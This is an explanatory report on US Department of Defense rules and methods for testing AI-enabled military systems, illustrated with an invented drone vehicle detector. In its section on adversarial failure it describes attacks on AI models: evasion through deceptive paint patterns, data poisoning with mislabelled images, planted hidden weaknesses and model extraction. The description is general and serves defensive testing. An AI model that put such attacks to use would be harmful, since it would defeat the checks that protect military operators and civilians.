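# How the US Department of Defense tests military AI for resistance to manipulation and reliability in operation

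## How the Pentagon tests a system and why AI is harder to test

The US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025, tests weapons, vehicles and software before it buys them in quantity and sends them to its forces. Testers test a system by collecting data on it under set conditions, then evaluate it by judging from the data what it can do. Systems that contain artificial intelligence go through the same process, with extra rules and guidance that the department has issued since 2024. The hardest AI systems to test use machine learning, in which developers fit a model to many examples instead of writing out its rules. Testers must find out whether such a system works reliably in the conditions of its mission and whether an enemy can manipulate it into failing.

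### Kinds of testing and the judgements they support

Developmental testing happens while engineers are still designing the system. It is meant to find faults early, when they are cheap to fix, and to check whether the product meets its specification.

Operational testing comes closer to real use. People like those who will later operate the system try it in realistic conditions, and testers judge whether it works for its mission. *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), the Department of Defense's general rule for operational and live fire testing, requires the tested system to represent the version that will be manufactured or delivered to units. Trained operators must run it in both ordinary and extreme natural conditions, against the threats that the department expects over the programme's life.

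Live fire testing covers survivability and lethality. Testers traditionally shoot at a vehicle carrying its normal load of fuel and ammunition, or fire a missile at a realistic target, and study the damage.

From this evidence, testers make up to four judgements. Effectiveness is whether a unit can accomplish its mission with the system. Suitability is whether the unit can keep the system in use, including its reliability, maintenance, safety and training. Survivability is whether the system and its users survive enemy action. Lethality is whether a weapon destroys or disables its target, and testers judge it only for systems that are part of a weapon. All four judgements are about the system as people use it, so testers cannot make any of them from an AI component's score alone. For example, an image classifier can be right nearly every time and still be useless to a unit if its answers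 arrive after the target has moved.

In practice the kinds of testing overlap. The department wants operational testers to reuse data from earlier tests wherever the data are good enough, and it requires a formal scoring process to decide which are. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) answers questions about the new rules in *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*. It says a contractor's results can count towards an operational evaluation if DOT&E validates them as representative of operations, but concedes that contractor tests often lack that realism.

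### Who does what

The programme manager, who runs the purchase, must ensure that independent testers of an AI system get the training data, the descriptions that go with it and the model's technical specifications. The Department of Defense requires this in *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) ("the 2024 manual"), which covers operational and live fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

Each military service has an operational test agency, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command, that plans and runs its operational tests. A larger number of organisations carry out live fire testing. DOT&E gives the examples of the Army's Aberdeen Test Center, the Air Force's 704th Test Wing and the Naval Air Warfare Center at China Lake.

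The operational test office oversees both. It chooses which programmes to cover, keeping one list for operational testing and another for live fire, and reports on them independently of the people who build and buy the systems. A programme normally leaves the list when no more major changes are expected. The office has warned that it may keep AI-enabled programmes on the list for longer, until it trusts the process for testing their updates.

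The under secretary for research and engineering oversees developmental testing but has less power. The under secretary approves the developmental test strategy only for one class of very large programme, called acquisition category ID. For other programmes under developmental oversight, the under secretary analyses the data and advises whoever makes the decision.

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) issues guidance and best practice on testing AI and works with the other two offices on common tools. A separate official, the milestone decision authority, receives the testers' reports and decides whether the programme moves on. The testers cannot pass or fail a system themselves, and the instruction and the manual do not give the CDAO that power either.

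### What the law requires before full production

Three sections of Title 10 of the United States Code, the federal law on the armed forces, stand behind these arrangements.

Section 139 of Title 10 creates the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). The statute, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *10 U.S.C. Chapter 4*, defines operational testing as "the field test, under realistic combat conditions" of weapons, equipment or munitions to determine their effectiveness and suitability. The President must choose the director solely for fitness, without regard to party, and must give both Houses of Congress the reasons for any removal. The services must report their test results to the director, open their records and admit observers on request, according to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §139*. The director may only advise on developmental testing. The section also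 requires an annual report by 31 January. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) is dated March 2026 and is signed by an official performing the duties of director. It came out some months after the Secretary of Defense cut the office's staff.

Section 139 puts no condition on production. Section 4171 does. Under that section of the U.S. Code's *Title 10*, a major weapon programme may not go beyond low-rate initial production (the first limited batches) until it has completed initial operational testing. The steps run in this order:

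1. The director approves the test plan in writing, including its funding, before operational testing starts.
2. The test takes place without the contractor's employees, except in roles they would also fill in combat, such as maintenance.
3. The director reports whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the items are effective and suitable for combat.
4. The Secretary of Defense and the defence committees of Congress receive the report. Only then may the department make its final decision to go beyond low-rate production.

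An assessment based only on computer modelling, simulation or a review of programme documents does not meet the requirement. PolicyRisk's more recent copy, *Title 10, §4171*, keeps these terms.

Section 4172 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code adds a requirement for live fire testing. A vehicle, weapon platform or conventional weapon that is a major system and has features to protect its users cannot go beyond low-rate production until it has undergone realistic survivability testing and Congress has received a report. Missiles and major munitions need realistic lethality testing on the same terms. Testing must happen early enough for engineers to correct the design. The Secretary of Defense can waive the tests by certifying to Congress that they would be "unreasonably expensive and impractical", but must then explain how the department will evaluate the system instead.

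Both production conditions are poorly suited to AI. They apply when a factory is about to speed up production, but a trained model has no such stage, because copying it costs almost nothing and the developer may replace it many times a year. The conditions also mainly cover the largest programmes, and many AI tools are too small or are not weapons. The main constraint on these tools is probably the department's own rules, which apply to every route of purchase. Congress did provide for one related case, in which the department puts a major programme into operational use before the full-production decision. The director must then report on the testing as soon as practicable.

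### The documents in force

The 2024 manual came out on the same day as Instruction 5000.98 and applies it to AI. Instruction 5000.98 replaced the operational and live fire parts of an older rule, *DoD Instruction 5000.89* (2020), which still governs developmental testing. For details on developmental testing, testers use two Department of Defense guidebooks, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). CDAO's four 2024 frameworks give advice on testing the model alone, its integration into a system, its fit with human users and its operational performance.

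The status column below is based on three official lists: the Department of War's *DoW Issuances* for instructions (as of 5 September 2026), its *DoW Manuals & Publications* for manuals (11 July 2026), and the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* (24 June 2026).

| Document | Date | Issuer | Binds or advises | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoD Instruction 5000.89 | 19 November 2020 | Research and engineering under secretary, with the operational test office | Binds, now for developmental testing | Still on the list |
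| DoD Instruction 5000.98 | 9 December 2024 | Operational test office | Binds | On the list, no amendment |
| DoD Manual 5000.101 (the 2024 manual) | 9 December 2024 | Operational test office | Binds | On the list, no amendment |
| CDAO's four frameworks | 2024 | CDAO | Advise | Outside the lists of binding issuances |
| Guidebook on AI-enabled systems | February 2025 | Research and engineering under secretary | Advises | No revision in the change log |
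| Guidebook on autonomous systems | September 2025 | Research and engineering under secretary | Advises | Not in the change log |

The lists do not show the two instructions or the manual as cancelled. The most closely related addition is Manual 5000.103, on cyber developmental testing, dated 25 February 2026.

DOT&E applies the new rules to new programmes, and to older ones only when they next update their test plans. It has promised to phase the rules in as guidebooks and worked examples appear. The director can also approve exceptions to the 2024 manual for programmes under oversight.

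The Department of Defense wrote the manual mainly for supervised learning, in which a model trains on examples that people have labelled with the right answer. It excluded generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) until test procedures for them mature. The February 2025 guidebook also leaves generative AI to a later edition. So by mid-2026 the binding AI test manual still did not cover the kind of AI behind chatbots and software agents.

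### Why learned systems strain the usual method

An invented example helps show the difficulty. Suppose a surveillance drone carries a model that finds military vehicles in the drone's video, draws a box around each one and sends the picture to an analyst, who decides what to do. The developer trained the model on labelled aerial images. All figures given below for the drone and the model are also invented.

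If programmers had written the detector by hand, it might contain a rule such as "report any object with tracks that is longer than four metres". A tester could read the rule, try objects just under and just over four metres, and trace any mistake to a line of code. The Department of Defense advises in its February 2025 guidebook that ordinary software testing is enough for this kind of hand-written AI.

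A learned detector contains no such rule. Its logic comes from patterns in the training images and is stored in numerical parameters, hundreds of millions of them in some vision models, which generally have no plain meaning individually. The tester therefore cannot tell from the design where the model is likely to fail. If most of the tanks in the training images stood on sand, the model may have come to depend on the sand, and nothing in the specification would reveal it. Testers therefore examine the training data too. The same dependence can cause a model that meets its target on the developer's images to perform poorly over a forest.

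The guidebook lists sensitivity to small changes among the reasons why test teams struggle to generalise from particular results. Testers of conventional equipment measure performance at a few points and infer the rest. If a radio works at ten kilometres and at twenty, it will very likely work at fifteen, because signal strength changes smoothly with distance. A learned model's performance may not change smoothly. The invented detector might find a truck in one frame and miss it in the next, after a shift in angle too slight for an analyst to notice. Successes on either side of an untested condition are therefore weaker evidence than they would be for the radio.

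The Department of Defense notes in the 2024 manual that several training runs on the same data can produce different models. Training usually starts from random parameter values and takes the examples in random order, so two runs can produce detectors that have the same average score but fail on different images. A finished detector's parameters are fixed, so it will normally give the same output for the same image, but a test result describes only the set of parameters tested. After retraining, testers have to treat the model as a new item and work out how much of the old evidence still applies. The manual requires test plans to set out when and how often developers retrain a model, including during the test itself, and which tests to repeat afterwards. Evaluators must also consider how compressing a model to fit different hardware can change its behaviour.

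Testers cannot try every possible input. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has 256^10,000 possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Nearly all of them are visual noise that no camera will ever record, so testers consider conditions such as light, season, altitude and dust instead. But ten conditions with five settings each still make 5^10, or 9,765,625, combinations, too many to pay for even one flight each.

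The manual lists several techniques for learning more from a limited number of trials. Combinatorial testing can cover every *pair* of settings instead of every full combination. Ten conditions form 45 pairs, each with 25 combinations of settings, for a total of 1,125 pairings. Each flight covers 45 of them, so testers need at least 25 flights, and a good design should require only a few dozen. This method assumes that failures come from pairs of conditions that someone thought to list. The detector may depend on something absent from the list, such as the way the radio link compresses the video. Testers can look for such problems with fuzz testing, which feeds a system random and unexpected inputs. Differential testing compares similar implementations and treats disagreement as a warning. Testers could run two versions of the detector on the same footage and examine only the frames where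 they differ. This takes little effort, but it misses any mistake that both versions share.

Even a thorough test of a model does not fully test the system that contains it. Military AI often depends on other equipment and on operating conditions that are hard to foresee, and one system may contain several models, each with its own training data. The Department of Defense also notes in its autonomous systems guidebook that when no human is in continuous control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user towards the designers, developers and testers. An analyst can dismiss a false alarm from the hypothetical detector, but if the same model steered the drone, people might not catch the error in time. If it selected targets, the department's directive on autonomous weapons would also apply.

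As a remedy, both guidebooks recommend testing earlier and continuing to test. The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook advises involving testers while the model is still being developed, so that they can help write requirements that are testable in practice and inform decisions about how forces will use the system. It also recommends supplementing physical trials with formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about a system's behaviour. This seems the right direction, but it is only advice, and following it would require skilled testers for much longer than a single trial before production would. GAO, the audit office of Congress, has pressed the department to put related ideas into policy, including a role for testers in acquisition strategies, iterative testing and continuing input from users. The department accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations in full and five in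 part, and rejected one.

### Ordinary failure and failure that an adversary causes

The failures described so far can happen without an enemy. Snow covers the ground, a new camera renders colours differently, and the hypothetical detector misses trucks that it would have found in summer. Testers can estimate how often these ordinary failures will happen if they sample the mission's conditions well, because conditions such as snow occur regardless of the detector's weaknesses.

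An adversary who wants to hide a truck looks for a paint pattern that defeats the detector and uses it on every truck. A pattern that would occur by chance once in ten million images could then appear in every image of the adversary's trucks, and a miss rate measured on ordinary footage would not reveal this weakness. Testers have to search for such inputs as an attacker would, and report how much effort, access and knowledge the search took.

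The Department of Defense's 2024 manual requires live fire testing to include four kinds of attack on AI. Evasion is deceiving a deployed system into giving a wrong output, as with the paint. Data poisoning is tampering with training, validation or test data, for instance by adding mislabelled trucks to the image collection. Interrogation is querying a system to obtain information. The manual defines the fourth, extraction, only as using AI to retrieve information from data, which describes a use of AI more than an attack on it. Security researchers normally use the term to mean copying a model, or recovering its training data, through access to the model.

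Accidental and deliberate failures are not always easy to separate. An enemy may hang a camouflage net to fool human eyes and also fool an AI detector without intending to. Bad labels damage a model whether they are mistakes or sabotage, so under the manual, test plans account for both inadvertent and malicious poisoning. The distinction still matters because it affects what testers do next. An accidental weakness calls for better data and a new measurement, but after fixing a deliberate one, testers have to assume that the attacker will try something else.

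Congress wrote the live fire testing law for shells and missiles, so applying it to these attacks stretches its original purpose. Section 4172 still defines realistic survivability testing as firing munitions at a system. DOT&E points to later legislation that extends survivability and lethality testing to non-kinetic threats, which do damage without physical force. It also admits that a lack of test capability and tools has hindered full evaluation, and plans to start with what it can do without new tests or resources.

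Responsibility for testing attacks on AI models is less settled than for firing at a tank. The service test agencies still handle cyber penetration testing, but the manual places attacks on AI models under live fire testing, where many of the established organisations built their expertise on physical damage. The programme manager for the hypothetical detector would need to find out early which organisation has people who know how to attack a vision model.

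## Deciding what must be tested and writing the test plan

Test planning for an AI system should begin before anyone signs a contract. In Instruction 5000.98, the Department of Defense tells the programme manager to set up an integrated test team while the acquisition strategy is still being developed. The team includes testers, users, intelligence staff, safety officers and, for AI systems, experts in machine learning. It writes the test strategy, which sets out what testers will examine, how, with what data and which decision the results will inform. Test organisations later write a more detailed plan for each test event.

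### Which rules apply

The 2024 manual applies in full to the hypothetical drone detector, however the department buys it, because the detector was trained on labelled images and is not generative AI.

The department has six standard ways of buying, called acquisition pathways. *Manual 5000.100* (DoD, 2024) gives one outline for test strategies on all six and adjusts the timing and emphasis for each. A large conventional programme updates its strategy at each major milestone. On the urgent pathway, testers plan one round of testing before deployment and another after it. On the software pathway, they fit their tests to frequent releases and automate many of the tests. The invented detector would probably follow the software pathway if the department bought it separately. If it came as part of a new drone, its tests would have to fit the drone's schedule. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense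 Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examine whether the software pathway can keep pace with systems whose data and models keep changing.

A planner who relies only on the 2024 documents could miss later changes, such as the DoW (2026) cyber testing manual and an April 2026 amendment to the instruction on the pathways. The Defense Acquisition University (DAU) records the amendment in its change log.

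The planner also needs to know whether the programme is on the oversight list, because this determines who approves the strategy. The operational test office can list a programme because it is expensive, because Congress or the department takes a strong interest in it, or because it provides a critical combat capability. It can also list one that makes a militarily significant change to an existing system, so a cheap detector could qualify.

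The director of the operational test office approves the strategy for a listed programme, and the milestone decision authority approves it for any other. Because the milestone decision authority also decides whether the programme moves forward, an unlisted programme's strategy gets a less independent check. The final version is due at least 30 days before the decision it supports, unless the parties agree on another date. Operational and live fire testing cannot start until the approver has accepted the strategy and its projected funding.

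### How much testing the system needs

The integrated test team makes two assessments to set the amount and focus of testing. The *risk-based level of test* determines how much new independent testing each decision needs and how much the team can rely on earlier data. The *mission-based risk assessment* identifies the failures and enemy actions that would most harm the mission, so testers can concentrate on them.

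The first assessment is based on an older method. In guidelines from 2003, DOT&E described two largely separate judgements: how likely a new increment of a system was to succeed, and how badly its failure would affect the mission. The test agency then proposed enough testing to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. DOT&E (2010) asked for a similar analysis of each capability in an information or business system.

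DoD now suggests nine factors for deciding how much testing a system needs. They include the system's complexity, the quality of its requirements and of earlier testing, how closely the test environment resembles operations, and how much harm a failure or compromise would do. The list has no weights or cut-off scores, so two competent teams could disagree about how much testing the same system needs. The strategy must include enough context to justify the proposed amount, which at least lets the approver challenge the team's reasoning.

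*Manual 5000.100* uses system-theoretic process analysis for the mission-based risk assessment. This hazard analysis method treats accidents and mission failures as losses of control. The team studies the system's design, ranks its vulnerabilities, works out the conditions in which an enemy could exploit them, and estimates the effect on the mission. It considers terrain, climate and all expected threats, including threats specific to AI components and combinations of attacks. The team updates the assessment as the system and the threats change.

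The results depend heavily on how people use the model. Suppose a unit uses the invented detector to sort drone images, so that analysts look first at those most likely to show a vehicle. A second unit uses the same model to cue a weapon, meaning that it proposes targets to a crew who decide whether to fire. A team might assess the two uses like this:

| | Sorting images for analysts | Cueing a weapon |
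|---|---|---|
| Most serious failure | A convoy passes unseen because its images are at the bottom of the queue | The crew fires at a civilian truck |
| Who could catch it | Nobody, if no analyst opens those images | The crew, if they have time and another view of the target |
| Likely enemy action | Disguising vehicles | Disguising vehicles or using decoys to draw fire |
| Use of the developer's earlier results | Can replace some new tests in well-sampled conditions | Helps with planning but replaces few new tests |
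| New independent testing | Images from new regions, and trials with analysts under a normal workload | Full trials with crews, decoys and civilian vehicles, plus simulation of dangerous cases |

The same error rate can also have very different consequences in different uses. Suppose the hypothetical detector raises a false alarm on one in every 1,000 images without a vehicle, and the drone sends 10,000 such images a day. Each of the ten daily false alarms would waste a few seconds of an analyst's time, but a weapon crew that acted on one could kill someone. The weapon therefore needs much more testing overall, though a missed vehicle may do more damage in sorting, because analysts may never know that the model missed it.

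### What the test strategy contains

Every test strategy covers three subjects: the mission and the system, the planned tests, and the people, equipment and money they require. The part on planned tests includes an *integrated decision support key*, which matches each coming decision with the evidence it needs. For the invented detector, one entry might match the decision to give the first version to a single squadron with a score on unfamiliar images, a two-week trial with analysts and a simulation of winter conditions. For each test, the team describes the conditions, the number of runs and, where appropriate, the statistical power, which is the chance that the test will reveal a real shortfall. The team must also state the limitations of its tests and suggest ways to reduce them.

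The Department of Defense adds requirements for AI in the 2024 manual. Two of them concern short documents that travel with the data and the model:

- A *data card* describes where a dataset came from, how people collected and labelled it, and what they intend it for. The invented detector's card might reveal that 80% of the images came from deserts, and that one contractor labelled all of them.
- A *model card* describes the model's intended use, its limitations and its measured performance in relevant conditions. It might warn that nobody has tried the detector on vehicles under snow.

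A tester who reads both cards can see where evidence is missing before paying for a test flight. But the cards are only as reliable as the people who write them, so testers also need access to the underlying data.

The strategy must also name the measures of performance. The manual gives accuracy, precision and recall as examples, and the team is expected to add measures suited to the mission. Precision is the share of the detector's reports that are correct, and recall is the share of real vehicles that it finds. The unit that sorts images might accept lower precision to get higher recall, while the weapon crew might need both to be high. Neither measure covers speed, so the team would need to add a limit on response time.

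Some conditions are too rare or dangerous to test live, so the strategy has to explain how simulation will help. Testers can combine real people using real equipment, real people using simulated equipment, and entirely simulated forces. They must first *verify* that the simulation matches its developers' description and *validate* it by checking how well it represents the real world. An authorised organisation then *accredits* it, or accepts it for a particular use. The operational test agency does this for simulations that support judgements of effectiveness and suitability. Validation has to cover the features that affect the model, because simulated snow could look convincing to a person but lack the sensor noise that confuses the detector.

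The strategy also needs a plan for evaluating the people and the machine together. For the image-sorting unit, testers could compare analysts who have the detector with analysts who do not, giving both groups the same footage and time limit. A separate safety plan covers hazards in functions that depend on AI, such as the weapon cue. The strategy must also address the department's ethical principles for AI.

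Finally, the team has to decide what will trigger a retest after fielding. Department of Defense Instruction 5000.98 calls for clear, quantifiable triggers, such as the passage of time or a major change in the environment or mission. "Retest if performance falls" is too vague, because there may be nobody measuring performance in the field. For the invented detector, better triggers would be any retraining, a new camera, deployment to a region missing from the test data, or six months since the last test. The programme manager has to fund the work each trigger requires, and a team that sets too many triggers may ignore some.

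### Who may see which data

The 2024 manual divides the data for an AI model into four sets:

| Dataset | Purpose | Does the developer see it? | Do government testers see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | To fit the model | Yes | Yes |
| Validation | To adjust settings and check learning during development | Yes | Yes |
| Test | To check the finished model's abilities and limits | Yes | Yes |
| Independent test | To judge operational performance on new data | No | Yes |

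The developer and the testers share the test set so that they evaluate the model consistently. If both run the hypothetical detector on the same images and get different scores, something else must differ, such as the software version or the rule for counting a correct detection. The developer can also study the detector's mistakes and fix them.

This sharing may lead the developer to choose versions of the model that happen to do well on those images. Suppose each of 20 versions of the invented detector would find 80% of vehicles in the long run. On a test set with 400 vehicles, a version's score typically varies by about two percentage points through chance alone, since √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02. If the 20 scores vary independently, the highest will average nearly 84%. The developer could honestly report that score, although no version is better than the others. On an independent test set,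 the chosen version would average 80%, because that set played no part in the choice.

The independent set must not share any example with the other three. It should represent real operations, draw on existing military planning scenarios, and include both familiar and new conditions. Developers commonly set aside part of one large collection for testing, usually 10 to 30% of the data, as the Department of Defense describes in its February 2025 guidebook. But if the collection contains only desert images, a random share of it will too, so it would not meet the manual's requirement for new conditions.

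The guidebook warns that representative data are not enough when a mission depends on rare events. If a missile launcher appears in one of every 10,000 images, a random set of 5,000 has about a 61% chance of containing none. Testers would have to add launcher images deliberately and report those results separately. They could use artificial images, but people cannot fully predict which patterns a model learns from, so nobody can be sure in advance that the artificial images contain those patterns.

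The developer also must not see the independent test data. The programme manager appoints a *trusted agent* to help the test organisations choose and maintain the test data, and the test organisations hold back the data for independent testing. For the invented detector, a government laboratory could keep the images on a separate network, run each new version there and return only a summary, since more detailed results would let the developer learn more about the hidden images. The manual provides for the independent set to grow over time, which also helps limit what the developer can learn.

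Neither the manual nor Instruction 5000.98 defines "trusted agent" or specifies who qualifies, and the programme manager, who has an interest in a good result, makes the appointment. The manual is also inconsistent about the "test datasets". One passage has developers and testers share them, while another has testers withhold them. The second passage probably means the independent test set, but a programme should settle this in its strategy before a contractor relies on the other reading.

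### What testers need from the contract

Testers can usually get a contractor's data only if the contract gives them the right to it. DoD therefore requires an early version of the test strategy in the request for proposals, so that bidders know what the government will ask for. The contract must let testers see the contractor's test plans before testing begins and give them access to its results and facilities. For AI, the 2024 manual extends this access to the training and validation data, the model's structure and trained parameters, and the training settings.

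Each kind of access makes a different check possible. If the vendor refuses, testers can still do something, but it is usually slower or less conclusive:

| What testers ask for | What it lets them do | What they can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and labels | Look for gaps, wrong labels, tampering and overlap with the independent test set | Test on footage recorded after the developer stopped collecting data |
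| Model structure and parameters | Examine the model directly and search for weaknesses with full knowledge of it | Send inputs to the finished system and study its outputs |
| Training methods and settings | Repeat the training and see how much the results vary | Compare the versions that the vendor releases |
| The contractor's test plans and results | Decide which earlier data to reuse | Run the tests again |

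Fresh footage is a useful substitute because the model cannot have trained on images that did not yet exist. However, testers cannot learn from it whether the training labels were wrong or whether someone planted a hidden weakness. Testers can still run field trials with operators, since these need only a working system. But if they don't know how the model works, they have less reason to expect a good result to hold in conditions they did not try.

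Vendors may have legitimate reasons to refuse access, such as protecting training methods or artificial training images that they regard as trade secrets. In its guidebook, the Department of Defense suggests asking for bids with different levels of access, so that the programme can compare the price of the data with the cost of the additional testing needed without it. If a vendor wanted an extra $2 million for access to the hypothetical detector's training data and the alternative was $3 million of test flights, paying for access would be cheaper and give stronger evidence. If the vendor refused all access, the programme manager could not give testers the access that the 2024 manual requires, and a programme on the oversight list would need an exception from the director.

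### Common planning failures

A common failure is *leakage*, in which information from the test data reaches the model during training. This can easily happen by accident with drone video. Suppose the developer of the invented detector randomly assigns 80% of video frames to training and 20% to testing. For about 96% of test frames (1 − 0.2 × 0.2), the model will have trained on the frame immediately before or after, which is nearly identical. The test score will then partly reflect how well the model has memorized those flights.

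The manual's ban on shared examples would not prevent this if testers took the independent set from the same flights, because no frame would appear in both sets. Assigning whole flights, and preferably whole regions, to one set or another is safer. Edited copies of images can cause a similar problem. The guidebook lists augmentation, which can include creating altered versions of real images, before the step that divides the data. A team that followed this order could put a picture in the training set and its mirror image in the test set. Teams should divide the original images before augmenting them.

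Vague requirements are harder to fix because they give testers nothing definite to measure. "The system shall detect vehicles accurately" does not specify which vehicles, under what conditions, or with how many errors. A testable requirement for the invented detector might be to find 90% of trucks in daylight from 3,000 metres, with no more than one false alarm every ten minutes, and to send each result within five seconds. Under Instruction 5000.98, the integrated test team should help write the requirements before it develops the strategy, and check that they are measurable, achievable and relevant to the mission.

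A requirement can be measurable and still cost too much to test. If users wanted the detector to work equally well in every climate, season and type of terrain, testing it could take more flights than the budget allows. The guidebook advises testers to check that they can afford to measure an AI system's performance well enough. It also advises against making AI itself a requirement, since users need vehicles found and designers should choose the technology. The guidebook explains this work in terms of JCIDS, the department's old process for setting requirements. According to DAU, a new process replaced it in January 2026, so planners need to adapt the advice.

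Bringing in testers late, which GAO has also criticised, makes the other failures more likely. By then the contract may give no right to the training data, the requirements may be fixed, and the developer may already have used every available image. Testers can still report problems, but the programme may have no time or money left to fix them. Instruction 5000.98 requires planners to allow time to fix faults and confirm the fixes before the next decision. Fixing a learned model may mean collecting new images, retraining and repeating earlier tests, so a schedule that allows only a few days for software corrections will probably be too short.

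## Measuring how reliable the model is

Testers usually measure a model by itself before they try it in a complete system. They run it on images whose contents they know and count its correct and incorrect answers. This is much cheaper than test flights and helps them decide which conditions to test in flight. In the 2024 manual, the Department of Defense defines accuracy, precision and recall but sets no pass mark and no minimum number of images. Each programme has to set both and justify them in its test strategy.

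### Counting correct and incorrect answers

Suppose testers cut footage from the invented drone into 100,000 image tiles, of which 100 contain a vehicle. The detector labels each tile "vehicle" or "no vehicle". It finds 95 of the vehicles (true positives, TP) and misses five (false negatives, FN). It also raises a false alarm on 1% of the 99,900 empty tiles, which makes 999 false positives (FP) and leaves 98,901 true negatives (TN).

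| Measure | Formula | Invented detector |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) | 98,996 / 100,000 = 99.0% |
| Recall, the share of vehicles found | TP / (TP + FN) | 95 / 100 = 95% |
| False alarm rate, the share of empty tiles wrongly reported | FP / (FP + TN) | 999 / 99,900 = 1% |
| Precision, the share of reports that are correct | TP / (TP + FP) | 95 / 1,094 = 8.7% |

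Precision is poor although the other figures look good, because empty tiles outnumber vehicles by 999 to one. If half the tiles had contained vehicles, the same recall and false alarm rate would have given a precision of about 99%. A developer could honestly report that figure from a balanced test set and still mislead a buyer. Testers can correct for the difference if they know p, the share of tiles that will contain vehicles on the mission:

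precision = (recall × p) / (recall × p + false alarm rate × (1 − p))

Accuracy is even less informative here. A program that always answered "no vehicle" would be 99.9% accurate, better than the detector. In its February 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense makes the same point using the example of a model that never predicts a terrorist attack and is almost always right.

Whether 8.7% precision is good enough depends on the use. If an analyst needs five seconds per tile, checking the 1,094 reports takes about an hour and a half, while checking all 100,000 tiles would take 139 hours. A unit that sorts images might therefore accept this precision, but a weapon crew could not, because more than nine in ten cues would be false alarms.

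Most detectors give each answer a score, and the programme chooses the threshold above which a score counts as a report. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more vehicles. The invented detector might give these results on the same tiles:

| Threshold | Vehicles found | False alarms | Precision | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 | 999 | 8.7% | 0.16 |
| Medium | 90 | 100 | 47% | 0.62 |
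| High | 80 | 10 | 89% | 0.84 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it gives them equal importance. The high threshold has the best F1 score, but it misses 20 vehicles. The guidebook warns that commanders usually prefer one model to another even when both have the same F1 score, and it advises testers to ask users how much each kind of error matters. Testers should also check which measure the developer optimised during training, since a model trained for the wrong balance may perform badly at every threshold. They can compare thresholds on a *ROC curve*, which plots recall against the false alarm rate.

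If the detector also estimates each vehicle's position, testers need to measure how far off those estimates are. Suppose 99 estimates are wrong by two metres and one is wrong by 200. The mean error is about four metres, but the root mean square error, which gives large errors more weight, is about 20 metres. The guidebook cautions that machine learning often produces extreme errors, so testers should report the worst cases as well as an average. Developers can train a model to limit its worst errors, but this usually makes its average performance somewhat worse.

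All these measures assume that the testers' labels are correct. People usually mark the true positions of objects by hand, as *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) notes in a review of testing methods for defence purchases. Labelling mistakes matter most when vehicles are rare. If labellers mislabelled a random 1% of the invented tiles, they would mark about 999 empty tiles as vehicles, ten times the number of real ones. The detector would correctly ignore nearly all of these, so its measured recall would fall from 95% to about 9.5%. Testers should therefore have a second person check the tiles on which the model and the labels disagree before they blame the model.

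Testers also need a rule for when a predicted box around a vehicle is close enough to the true box. A common rule divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, and requires a result of at least 0.5. If the prediction is four pixels off in both directions, a box 100 pixels wide and high scores 0.85 and passes, but a box 20 pixels wide and high scores 0.47 and fails, even though an analyst could still easily find the vehicle. Two teams with different rules can therefore report different recall for the same model.

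### Checking whether confidence scores are right

Operators may see the detector's confidence score as a percentage and use it to decide how closely to check a report. *Calibration* is how well those percentages match how often the detector is correct. If the detector is well calibrated, about 90% of the reports it makes with 90% confidence are correct.

To measure it, testers sort the reports into groups with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share that were correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by group size:

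error = Σ (reports in group / all reports) × |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose a detector makes 600 reports with an average confidence of 90%, of which 84% are correct, and 400 with an average confidence of 60%, of which 61% are correct. The average error, weighted by the number of reports, is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 1, or four percentage points. This average doesn't show the more serious problem, that the detector is overconfident on the reports operators are most likely to trust.

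A model that is well calibrated on one set of images may be poorly calibrated on another. If the hypothetical detector gave every report 99% confidence, it would be well calibrated on the balanced test set, where 99% of its reports are correct. On the mission footage, only 8.7% of its reports would be correct. Testers should measure calibration on footage with a realistic share of vehicles, or adjust the confidence scores for the difference in that share.

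The 2024 manual defines neither calibration nor the false alarm rate, so a programme that needs these measures has to add them itself. The Department of Defense's *AI Test & Evaluation Specialist* job description makes a trained tester responsible for choosing and documenting such measures. Its examples include confidence levels and specificity, which is one minus the false alarm rate.

### How many trials support a claim

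A score from a small test may depend heavily on chance. If the invented detector finds 95 of 100 vehicles, and each vehicle is an independent trial, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true recall runs from about 89% to 98%. The result is therefore consistent with a detector that misses one vehicle in ten.

Testers can work out in advance how many trials they need. Suppose the true chance of success is R. The chance of n successes in a row is R^n. To claim a reliability of at least R with confidence C, testers want this to be no more than 1 − C, so that a worse model would be unlikely to pass by luck. Solving for n gives:

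n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For 99% reliability at 95% confidence, this is ln(0.05) / ln(0.99), or 298.1, so testers need 299 trials without a failure. The number rises quickly with the claim:

| Reliability claimed, at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

If one trial fails, testers need 473 trials to support the 99% claim. They should decide before the test how many failures to allow, because adding trials until the result looks good raises the chance of passing a bad model.

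A test that permits no failures can also reject good models. A detector that fails 0.1% of the time, a tenth of the permitted rate, still has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. A larger test that allows a few failures distinguishes good models from bad ones more reliably, but costs more.

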